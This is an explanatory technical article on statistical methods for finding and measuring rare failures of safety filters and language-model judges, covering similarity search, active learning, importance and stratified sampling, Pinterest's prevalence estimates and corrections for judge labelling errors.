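Google uses similarity between ads in a system that checks whether an ad is offensive in response to a particular search. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" may be fine in general but not for someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, started with ads that people had labelled offensive and linked them to others with similar pictures or landing pages. An algorithm spread the "offensive" label along these links, and the team used ads that received enough of it to find borderline search-and-ad pairs. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train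 a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a smaller, faster one.

In a live test, users saw over 80% fewer offensive pairs with the new filter than with the old one, with no increase in false alarms. An automated rater made those judgements. Kumar and colleagues also changed the filter's design and trained it on the large model's labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the search for similar ads alone.

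Similarity also helps when an AI model gives unsafe replies to a prompt only some of the time. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 2% of the time, five tries will all be safe in about 90% of cases, but 150 tries will reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so a team can use similarity to decide which ones to rerun.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public AI safety test. They ran each prompt five times on two open models and trained a program to predict failures from each prompt's wording and meaning. They then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed and checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 tries per prompt.

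| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts with no failure in five tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed within 150 tries | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failure rate among the top-ranked 10% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

For Qwen, rerunning only the top-ranked tenth of prompts would take about 370 replies for each failing prompt found, compared with about 930 for rerunning all the prompts. But the team would miss three-quarters of the prompts with hidden failures.

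A much simpler ranking did nearly as well as the trained program. It scored each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the trained program. A team can therefore start by rerunning the prompts most like its known failures.

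The share of unsafe replies hardly changed with more tries per prompt. For Qwen it was 7.50% after five tries and 7.54% after 150, and for Gemma it was 0.63% both times. The extra tries showed which prompts could fail, but they weren't needed to estimate the overall rate. Some of the hidden failures may be labelling mistakes, because an automated judge labelled the replies and agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200. Even a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand would record at least one failure for 14% of completely safe prompts after 150 tries.

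### Confident misses

Uncertainty sampling never shows reviewers a violation that the filter scores as clearly harmless. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates this weakness with photos of cats. People check only the photos where a model has low confidence about whether there is a cat, so its high-confidence mistakes go uncorrected.

Researchers often call these confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* describes a classifier trained on biased data, in which all the cats had light fur and all the dogs had dark fur. It labelled dogs with light fur as cats with high confidence. Asking people to review the photos it was least certain about would probably not have revealed this error. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) rules out active learning as a way to discover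 such errors, but that is too strong for selection rules that don't depend on the model's confidence.

Silcock and Löwe tested the problem by searching social media comments for hate speech about religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the comments. They started with 50 hateful comments about Muslims, 50 comments outside the target category and no hate speech about any other religion. They then used each rule to select ten batches of 100 comments for labelling. The table shows how much hate speech the final classifiers caught, averaged over 25 runs.

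| Selection rule | Hate speech about Muslims caught | Hate speech about other religions caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 2% |
| Disagreement (BALD) | 23% | 9% |
| Core-Set | 30% | 16% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Uncertainty sampling found 69 more hateful comments to label, whereas random selection would have found around ten. Its classifier was still far worse, even for hate speech about Muslims, which is a good reason not to judge a selection rule only by the number of violations in its batches.

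The biased start is only part of the explanation. When Silcock and Löwe started with hate speech about all the religions, the classifier trained using uncertainty sampling still caught only 5% of hate speech. The task was hard for every rule, and at least four in five of the comments each classifier flagged were false alarms.

Discriminative active learning and Core-Set both look for unfamiliar comments without using the classifier's score. Discriminative active learning found 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about religions missing from the starting set, while Core-Set did no better than random selection. Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference.

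The result was different for news articles. The researchers started with world news and left out sport, the other half of the target category. Every rule except random selection produced a classifier that caught 86% to 91% of the sports articles, probably because a few labelled examples were enough for it to recognise the rest. Uncertainty sampling had the highest F1 score, 0.73, compared with 0.63 for discriminative active learning. Uncertainty sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when new kinds of violation are easy to recognise, but a team rarely knows in advance whether they will be.

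The categories in these experiments were about a hundred times more common than a violation found in one message in 10,000. Most earlier comparisons with modern language models used categories that made up at least 5% of the data. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) notes that research on active learning with large pretrained models has not systematically studied unbalanced categories or wrong labels.

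### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reserve a permanent share of every batch for random messages that the filter passed. For the service with 100 million messages and 100 misses a day, reviewers who read 1,000 random passed messages a day would find a miss about once every three years. If the filter got much worse and one passed message in 10,000 was a violation, they would find one about every ten days. A random share is therefore mostly useful for catching large failures. It also gives every passed message a known chance of review, which the team needs if it later weights the results to estimate a failure rate.

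A second model can make the search much faster. If it flags half of the filter's misses and one in every thousand permitted messages, then on a full day of passed messages it would flag 50 misses and about 100,000 permitted messages. Reviewers would read about 2,000 messages for each miss instead of a million. The main drawbacks are the computing power required and the false alarms. Running the second model on 1% of traffic would leave reviewers with about 1,000 flagged messages a day, including one miss every two days.

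The gain depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. In Google's advertising system, the large model that labelled the training data also occasionally checks the smaller model on live traffic. This check can't detect any mistakes the smaller model may have learned from the large one. To reduce shared blind spots, Kumar and colleagues used a larger model with a different design for the live test, but both large models are versions of Gemini and may still share some.

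User reports can reveal content the filter missed, whatever score the filter gave it, and the users who send them are unpaid. But reading the reports takes effort, and many are mistaken or repeated. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, its Gemini models helped staff act on more than four times as many user reports about ads in 2025 as in 2024. Reports also come only after someone has seen the content.

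Novelty search doesn't require anyone to have noticed a problem first, but many of its labels go to harmless oddities. In the news experiment, discriminative active learning selected 83 articles from the wanted category, while uncertainty sampling selected 219 with the same budget. Silcock and Löwe tried to fix this by drawing half of each batch from items the classifier had put in the wanted category. For the hate speech task, this reduced recall on the missing religions from 55% to 37%, because the search again depended on the classifier's mistakes.

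A safety team can waste fewer labels by using early results to decide which cases people review next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* does this with a bandit algorithm. Such algorithms generally try several options, return more often to those that have worked best and occasionally try the others again. A safety team could treat groups of similar messages that the filter passed as the options, and count each confirmed miss as a success.

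The number of confident misses in a group can be misleading, because some are expected even when the filter's scores are accurate. If 10,000 messages each have a 1% chance of being violations, about 100 of them will be. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore recommends looking for groups where mistakes are more common than the scores imply. Finding 300 violations among those 10,000 messages would suggest that the filter has a blind spot for that group.

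People can also search for confident misses themselves. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find cases that a model got wrong while being confident in its answer. Workers can draw on knowledge that may be missing from both the filter and the pool, such as a new slang word, but finding each case takes them more effort than labelling a message that a program has already selected.

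A team can divide its labelling budget among several of these methods and record which one selected each case. It can then compare confirmed misses per thousand labels to see where extra labels are most useful. It should keep a share of the budget for randomly selected cases, even when they reveal no misses. Markov and colleagues adjusted their mix of methods as OpenAI's traffic changed and different categories needed the most improvement.

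## Estimating a rare failure rate from a targeted sample

Cases chosen because they look suspicious contain far more violations than ordinary traffic, so the share of violations among them is a poor guide to how often the filter fails in use. A team can still estimate the true failure rate from such a sample if it knows how likely each item was to be selected. It then gives more weight to the items that were unlikely to be selected.

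### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

Suppose a filter passes 100 million items. One million of them have fairly high scores, but below the blocking threshold, and 0.9% of these are violations. The other 99 million have low scores, and 0.001% of these are violations. Human reviewers label 5,000 items from each group.

| | High scores | Low scores | All passed items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
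| Items | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Violations | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 |
| Items in the sample | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations expected in the sample | 45 | 0.05 | 45 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 200 | 1 in 19,800 | |

The residual prevalence is about 0.01%, so a random sample of 10,000 passed items would contain about one violation. The targeted sample, which is the same size, contains about 45, nearly all with high scores. Dividing 45 by 10,000 gives a rate of 0.45%, which is 45 times too high because high-score items make up half of the sample but only 1% of the items the filter passed.

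To correct this, the team counts each high-score item as 200 items and each low-score item as 19,800. The 45 violations then represent 9,000, and the estimated rate is 0.009%. In general, if *π*ᵢ is the probability that item *i* enters the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate for *N* items is

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled items. A violation with a 1 in 200 chance of selection appears in one of every 200 possible samples and adds 200 to the sum when it does, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimate is therefore right on average however the team chose the probabilities, provided every violation had some chance of selection. Poor scores make it noisier without pushing it consistently up or down.

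An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a team that draws only one sample. In this example, 95% of samples contain no low-score violation and give an estimate near 0.009%. Nearly all the others contain one, which adds 19,800 to the count and raises the estimate to about 0.029%. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless low-score item as a violation has the same effect.

### More failures, weaker bound

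Dividing items into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratified sampling. If group *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of all items and has a violation rate *p*ₕ, and the team labels *m*ₕ items from it, then

overall rate = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

and the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*m*ₕ.

The table compares three ways to allocate 10,000 labels. The upper bounds assume one violation in a random sample and none among the low-score items in the stratified samples. For simplicity, they also assume that the rate in the high-score group is known.

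| Sample | Violations expected | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 at random | 1 | 0.0100% | 0.047% |
| 5,000 high, 5,000 low | 45 | 0.0046% | 0.068% |
| 2,300 high, 7,700 low | 21 | 0.0041% | 0.048% |

The equal split finds 45 times as many violations as the random sample, but its upper bound is higher. If the team finds no violations in 5,000 low-score items, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% for the rate in that group, which is six times the residual prevalence across all passed items. Even if the team labelled all one million high-score items, the overall upper bound would stay at 0.068%, so the team can reduce it only by labelling more low-score items.

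The standard errors in the table depend on the true rates, which the team doesn't know. If it finds no low-score violations and puts a rate of zero into the variance formula, it gets a standard error of 0.0013% and an interval of roughly 0.006% to 0.012%. This interval is narrow because it leaves out the group that causes most of the uncertainty. If the true low-score rate were 0.01%, ten times higher than in the example, the residual prevalence would be 0.019%. About 61% of samples would still contain no low-score violations, and from those the team would usually report much the same narrow interval.

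The last row of the table uses Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance by sampling each group in proportion to

*W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

The allocation for estimating the failure rate assigns more than three-quarters of the labels to low-score items because there are so many of them, even though hardly any are violations. A team that mainly wants new failures to learn from would label high-score items almost exclusively. It helps to decide in advance how many labels to use for each purpose.

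### Importance sampling and effective sample size

Importance sampling does without groups and gives each item its own chance of selection. If the team makes *m* draws and picks item *i* with probability *q*ᵢ each time, the estimate is

estimated rate = (1/*m*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × (1/*N*)/*q*ᵢ.

The fraction (1/*N*)/*q*ᵢ is the item's chance of being picked in a plain random draw divided by its chance in the targeted one. The same weighting works for a model's many possible replies to a single prompt.

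The ideal sampler would pick only violations, all with equal probability, and give the exact rate from a single draw, but building it would require already knowing which items are violations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives a more practical rule for testers who have a model that predicts how likely each test case is to fail. They sample each case in proportion to the square root of that probability. In the example, high-score items are 900 times as likely to be violations as low-score ones, so the rule makes each one 30 times as likely to enter the sample. This is almost exactly the Neyman allocation. The equal split makes them 99 times as likely, which is too high for the most precise estimate.

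Unequal weights usually cost some precision. Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures this cost from the weights *w*ᵢ alone:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

For the equal split, with 5,000 weights of 200 and 5,000 of 19,800, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 5,100. If the team used its 10,000 labels to estimate something unrelated to the scores, such as the share of passed messages in Spanish, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 5,100 random items. The sample gives a much more precise estimate of the violation rate, because the scores help to find violations. A random sample would need about 47,000 items to match its true standard error. Kish's formula is therefore a useful warning about uneven weights, but a poor measure of how precisely a team has estimated a rare failure rate.

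### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues, whose paper on the system dates from February 2026, give each item a sampling weight based on its views that day, *C*, and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, *s*:

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*).

An item's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly the sample favours widely seen and risky items, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant *ε* gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. New items often have no score yet, so Pinterest can give them the day's median score so that they can still be selected.

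A language model labels each sampled item, with *y* = 1 for a violation. The prevalence estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the sample:

prevalence = Σ (*Cy*/*p*) / Σ (*C*/*p*).

The numerator estimates the views of violating content and the denominator estimates all views. With Pinterest's settings, an item with twice the views is also twice as likely to be in the sample, so views cancel out of each item's weight and leave 1/(*s* + *ε*). A violation with a score of 0.5 therefore counts as about 2, and one with a score of 0.01 counts as about 100.

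The system can draw the sample in a single pass, without holding tens of millions of items in memory. It gives each item a random number *U* between 0 and 1, calculates −log(*U*)/*w* and keeps the items with the smallest results. It also records where each sampled item's views came from, so one sample can give separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of content.

In three policy areas, Pinterest's targeted samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each area and can detect relative changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% with 80% power. A 5% rise, for example, would take prevalence from 0.100% to 0.105%. Pinterest alerts a staff member when prevalence changes by more than the detectable amount from one week to the next.

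Pinterest doesn't publish the prevalence, but violations in these three areas probably account for more than one view in 10,000. To detect a 5% change between two weekly averages, a sample needs at least 900 violations a day. If prevalence were 0.01% and the sample contained violations at 11 times that rate, 10,000 labels a day would include about 11 violations. The smallest detectable change would then be about 45%, or 14% with 100,000 labels a day.

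Favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues tried different values of *γ* on an artificial population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, with 10,000 labels per sample. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At *γ* = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1. At that setting, an item scoring 0.8 is 256 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular one scoring 0.2, so a few low-score items with very large weights dominate the estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest *γ* that yields enough violations.

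They also made the risk scores less accurate, as might happen when a model becomes outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed despite the wider intervals, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations it finds. When it replaces the model that supplies the scores, it calculates the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree.

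A single heavily weighted violation can still cause a false alarm in practice. Pinterest therefore relabels the same sample after an alert and sends the violations that most affected the estimate to policy experts.

### Learning where failures concentrate

Pinterest already had risk scores to guide its sampling, but Kim and colleagues had to learn which of the maths problems they generated from nine templates were likely to cause failures. Three small models answered each problem several times, and a case counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

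To find the failures, they used the cross-entropy method:

1. Start by making every value of every variable equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and collect the failures.
3. Calculate how common each value is among the failures, weighting each failure to correct for how it was sampled.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds, mix the learned probabilities with the original ones, draw the final sample and weight the results.

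For instance, one template asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest from a field of a given size. The size had nine possible values, but 81% of the failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when it was 35. The sampler learns to choose 35 much more often, and the weights correct for this in the final estimate.

The table shows some of the savings when the original probabilities made up 10% of the final mix. A saving of 10 means that random sampling needed ten times as many problems to get an equally narrow confidence interval.

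| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Estimated failure rate | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
| gpt-oss, coloured balls | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |

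The saving of 156 is exceptional. Most savings were above 2, and only a few were above 10. The method tended to save more when each vote included more answers, because voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently on certain inputs. It saved almost nothing where failures were spread widely, as in the popcorn problem, because there was little to learn. These savings also come from the best combination of batch size and final sample size, which a team would not know in advance.

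The method also needs some failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 0.01%, ten rounds of 500 problems would find none about 61% of the time, and in those cases the sampler would still be choosing at random. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because 100,000 problems had produced no failures. The lowest rate they estimated with the method was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000, and they hope to eventually measure rates of one in 100,000.

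A safety team could try the same approach on a grid of synthetic chats that vary in number of speakers, spelling and language. Most filters always give the same text the same score, so random slips should be less of a problem. But the sampler treats the variables as independent, so it may learn slowly if a filter fails only on a particular combination, such as misspelt digits in Korean. The result would also reflect the mix of cases in the grid, so the team would need to reweight the cases to match real traffic.

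### Active testing

Active testing chooses which items to label in order to measure a model, rather than to improve it as active learning does. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct label for each item. It samples an item more often if those predictions suggest the model under test is likely to do badly on it, then weights the results to remove the bias this introduces.

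They tested the method on tasks such as recognising hate speech in forum posts, with budgets of up to 400 labels. It typically reduced the error in the estimated performance by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to guide the testing of a model ten times larger.

The method did badly in one case, a set of film reviews, because of wrong labels. The tested model sometimes confidently disagreed with the label. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 most extreme examples and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. Removing items like these solved the problem. A safety team faces a similar risk, because an apparent confident miss may be a labelling mistake.

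Weights for individual items can also be unstable. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the earlier method to models that write out their answers, and it did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were had very large weights.

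Liu and colleagues switched to stratified sampling. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The team uses an approximate version of Neyman allocation to decide how many questions to label in each group, and samples at random within each group. Since every question in a group has the same weight, one bad prediction can't dominate the result. The estimate is also right on average, even if the grouping is poor.

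On four public tests, this took 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. Neyman allocation needs about one-sixth as many labels as random sampling in the example with 100 million passed items. The gain is larger there because violations are rare and the scores separate them well. Neither active-testing study measured a failure rate near 0.01%, and even in the hate speech data 11% of the posts were hateful.

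### Failures that the sampler almost never reaches

Every violation needs some chance of selection, but a tiny chance is of little practical use. Suppose users invent a new slang trick, and the filter passes 100 million items a day, including 10,000 violations that use the trick. These violations add 0.01 percentage points to the residual prevalence. The filter gives each of them a score of 0.0001, while the average score of passed items is 0.02. If the team draws 10,000 items a day in proportion to their scores, it will find one of these violations about once every 200 days. That single message will count as two million violations and raise the day's estimated prevalence by two percentage points, while the estimates for the other 199 days will miss the trick entirely.

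The calculated error doesn't show whether the sampler has missed a kind of failure, because it depends only on the items in the sample. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a simple case in which a system fails when a measurement is either very high or very low. If the sampler concentrates on very high values, the estimate will usually be close to the probability of a very high value alone, and the reported error can look reasonable. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an example with four equally likely kinds of failure. A sampler aimed at one of them estimated the failure rate at a quarter of its true value, again with a small reported error.

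Very uneven weights suggest that an estimate is unreliable, but *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) points out that roughly equal weights do not prove it is reliable. If the sample contains nothing from a region, it also lacks the large weights that would have revealed the problem.

When a team already knows several kinds of failure, it can reserve part of the sample for each. In the example with four kinds of failure, a sampler that did this stayed within 2% of the true rate. To find failures that nobody knows about, the sampler needs to explore more widely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a second distribution that produces extreme inputs more often, and gradually reduces its share as the sampler learns.

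Arief and colleagues suggest calculating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of estimating the rate directly. They train a classifier to find a region certain to contain all the failures, then estimate how often inputs fall inside it. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the bound is too high, but the bound is still valid. The guarantee requires the set of failures to have a regular geometric shape, which may be plausible for speeds and distances in a driving simulator but is hard to justify for chat messages.

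The simplest protection is to draw part of every sample completely at random, as Kim and colleagues do in their final step. If 10% of the draws are random, no item can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a fully random sample. In the slang example, the team would then find the trick about once every ten days, and each find would raise that day's estimate by about 0.1 percentage points instead of 2. The chance of missing the trick for a month would be about 5%.

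## When labelling errors are more common than the failures

Weighting corrects for the way a team chose its sample, but it can't correct wrong labels. When violations are rare, a judge model that mislabels only one permitted item in a thousand can still be wrong about most of the items it flags, just as a filter can be wrong about most of the items it blocks.

Suppose a filter passes a million items, 100 of which are violations, and a judge model labels every item. The judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

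| | Violations | Permitted items | All passed items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's flags give an estimated residual prevalence of 0.109%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. The flag rate is also a poor measure of progress, because it would fall by only 4% if a better filter let through half as many violations.

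### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard remedy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts by splitting the flags into correct and wrong ones. If *θ* is the true rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its wrong-flag rate, then

flag rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* rearranges this equation to give

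*θ* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction, with a confidence interval, whenever a language model does the judging.

The trouble is that the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in *f* can ruin the result.

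| Assumed wrong-flag rate | Corrected estimate | Violations per million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.09% | 0.021% | 211 |
| 0.10% | 0.010% | 100 |
| 0.11% | −0.001% | −11 |

An error in the recall does much less harm. If the team assumes 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.011%.

Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film dataset, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. Its judge, GPT-5.4, wrongly flagged three of 94 pairs of review comments as similar, so any flag rate below 3.2% is corrected to zero. With only 94 pairs, the true wrong-flag rate could be anywhere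 from about 0.7% to 9%, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that no pairs are similar.

A confidence interval should include this uncertainty, but many don't. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four intervals for the corrected rate. Three treat the test's error rates as known exactly, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

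A judge's error rates can change with the model being judged, so measuring them once and reusing them can give wrong results. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. The measure of judge quality was Youden's J, which is recall minus the wrong-flag rate and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one comparison favoured the weaker model with high confidence.

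The judge in the example has a J of 0.90, but its estimates can still be badly wrong when violations are so rare. Suppose a new version of the filter lets through as many violations as the old one but more harmless lookalikes, so the judge's wrong-flag rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. A team that still uses 0.10% will estimate the new version's residual prevalence at 0.032% and wrongly conclude that it is three times worse.

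Pinterest's daily prevalence system avoids some of these problems by leaving the correction out of its main figure. Dobi and colleagues describe the correction as optional, and Pinterest prefers to monitor the labelling model's error rates over time. The raw figure is useful for tracking trends only while those error rates stay steady. In the example, a rise in the wrong-flag rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would increase the raw figure by 9% even if the number of violations did not change.

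### How many labels the correction needs

Experts can measure the wrong-flag rate by labelling randomly chosen permitted items and counting how many the judge flagged. The table shows how much uncertainty this leaves in the corrected estimate, ignoring all other sources of error.

| Permitted items labelled | 95% margin of error | Margin relative to the true rate of 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | ±0.040 points | ±400% |
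| 475,000 | ±0.010 points | ±100% |
| 1.9 million | ±0.005 points | ±50% |
| 12 million | ±0.002 points | ±20% |

With 30,000 labels, the corrected estimate would be negative almost a third of the time. Experts who ignored the judge and labelled random passed items would need about 960,000 labels to get within 20% of the true rate. Correcting the estimate by measuring the judge's wrong-flag rate would take about twelve times as much work.

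Even if we knew the wrong-flag rate exactly, we could not calculate the number of violations in these million items precisely. The judge would wrongly flag 1,000 items on average, but the number could easily be 940 or 1,060 by chance, so the corrected number of violations would usually fall between 30 and 170.

Most of those expert labels are unnecessary, however. Experts need to read only the items that the judge flagged, because an unflagged item can't be a wrong flag.

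### Two-stage review

In two-stage review, the judge screens every item and people check every flag. In the example, experts read 1,090 items and confirm 90 violations, about one for every 12 they read. A random sample would give them one for every 10,000. Because the experts check each flag, the team can count the wrong ones instead of estimating their number.

The ten violations that the judge didn't flag are still missing. If the team knows the judge's recall, it can allow for them:

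total violations = confirmed violations / recall = 90 / 0.9 = 100.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, flag rate × precision / recall, and notes that it is exact only if precision and recall are the same in the new data as where the team measured them. Checking every flag measures precision in the new data, so only recall has to be assumed. Small errors in the assumed recall change the estimate fairly little, but large ones change it a lot. The same 90 confirmed violations would imply a total of 113 at a recall of 80%, and 450 at a recall of 20%.

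Recall can be as low as 20%. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and has a built-in judge to check its conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the system's automatic pass-or-fail check passed every conversation. When a check flags nothing, neither the Rogan-Gladen correction nor a review of flags can recover the true failure rate.

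The judge had often flagged the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 were about mistakes with the shopping basket or order confirmation. The scoring scheme had no category for such mistakes, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the pass-or-fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A safety team could miss violations in the same way if its judge has no category for them or nobody receives the judge's notes.

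The reviewers who check the flags also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 1,000 wrong flags, they add ten false violations to the count, which is tolerable. They may be less careful if they can see what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. A team can hide the verdict and mix in some unflagged items so that reviewers don't assume the judge flagged everything they see.

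### Estimating what the judge missed

A team can measure the judge's recall by adding known violations to the stream that the judge reads, without showing them to users. Suppose the team adds 300 violations that the filter passes, and the judge catches 270. Its measured recall is 90%, and the exact method gives 95% confidence that its recall on violations of this kind is at least 86.7%. At that lower limit, the 90 confirmed violations would imply about 14 misses instead of ten.

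This requires only 300 expert labels, and the team may already have them in its golden set. But the planted cases must be as hard for the judge as the real violations that get past the filter. If the judge catches 90% of the planted cases but only 45% of the real ones, then 90 confirmed violations mean there were 200 in total, and the judge missed 110 of them. The best cases to plant are filter misses from user reports, random audits or red-teamers. A team should leave out misses that the judge itself found, because it will probably catch those again and appear better than it is.

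Experts can instead read a random sample of the items that the judge didn't flag. This can reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, but it takes far more labels. The table shows how many items experts must read, without finding a violation, to put an upper limit on the number of misses with 95% confidence.

| Upper limit on the judge's misses | Unflagged items to read | Chance of finding none if the judge missed ten |
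|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 50 | 58,000 | 55% |
| 20 | 139,000 | 22% |

After checking all 1,090 flags, experts would have to read another 30,000 items just to show that there are no more than about 190 violations in total. This random check covers all kinds of violation, but planted cases give a tighter estimate for the known kinds. A team can use both, with the random sample large enough to detect a serious failure of the judge.

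### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a smaller number of expert labels. The judge labels a large pool of items, and both the judge and the experts label a random sample. The team then uses the sample to correct the judge's average error:

estimate = judge's flag rate in the pool + average of (expert label − judge label) in the sample.

A label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted item. In the example, the judge flags 0.109% of items, and the expert labels are on average 0.099 percentage points lower than the judge's, which gives an estimate of 0.01%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, and the team doesn't have to estimate recall or the wrong-flag rate separately.

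For rare violations, this basic version is worse than ignoring the judge. The judge disagrees with the experts on about 1,010 items per million, while only 100 per million are violations. Measuring the average disagreement therefore takes about ten times as many expert labels as measuring the violation rate directly to the same precision.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge less influence:

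estimate = expert rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's flag rate in the pool − judge's flag rate in the sample).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 removes the judge from the estimate. In the example, the best value is about 0.083 when the pool is much larger than the sample. This almost equals the judge's precision, so each flag in effect counts as one-twelfth of a violation.

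*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the tuned method reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. When violations are rare, this fraction is about the judge's precision times its recall. These are the savings for a judge with 90% recall when 0.01% of items are violations.

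| Judge's wrong-flag rate | Precision | Expert labels saved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 81% |

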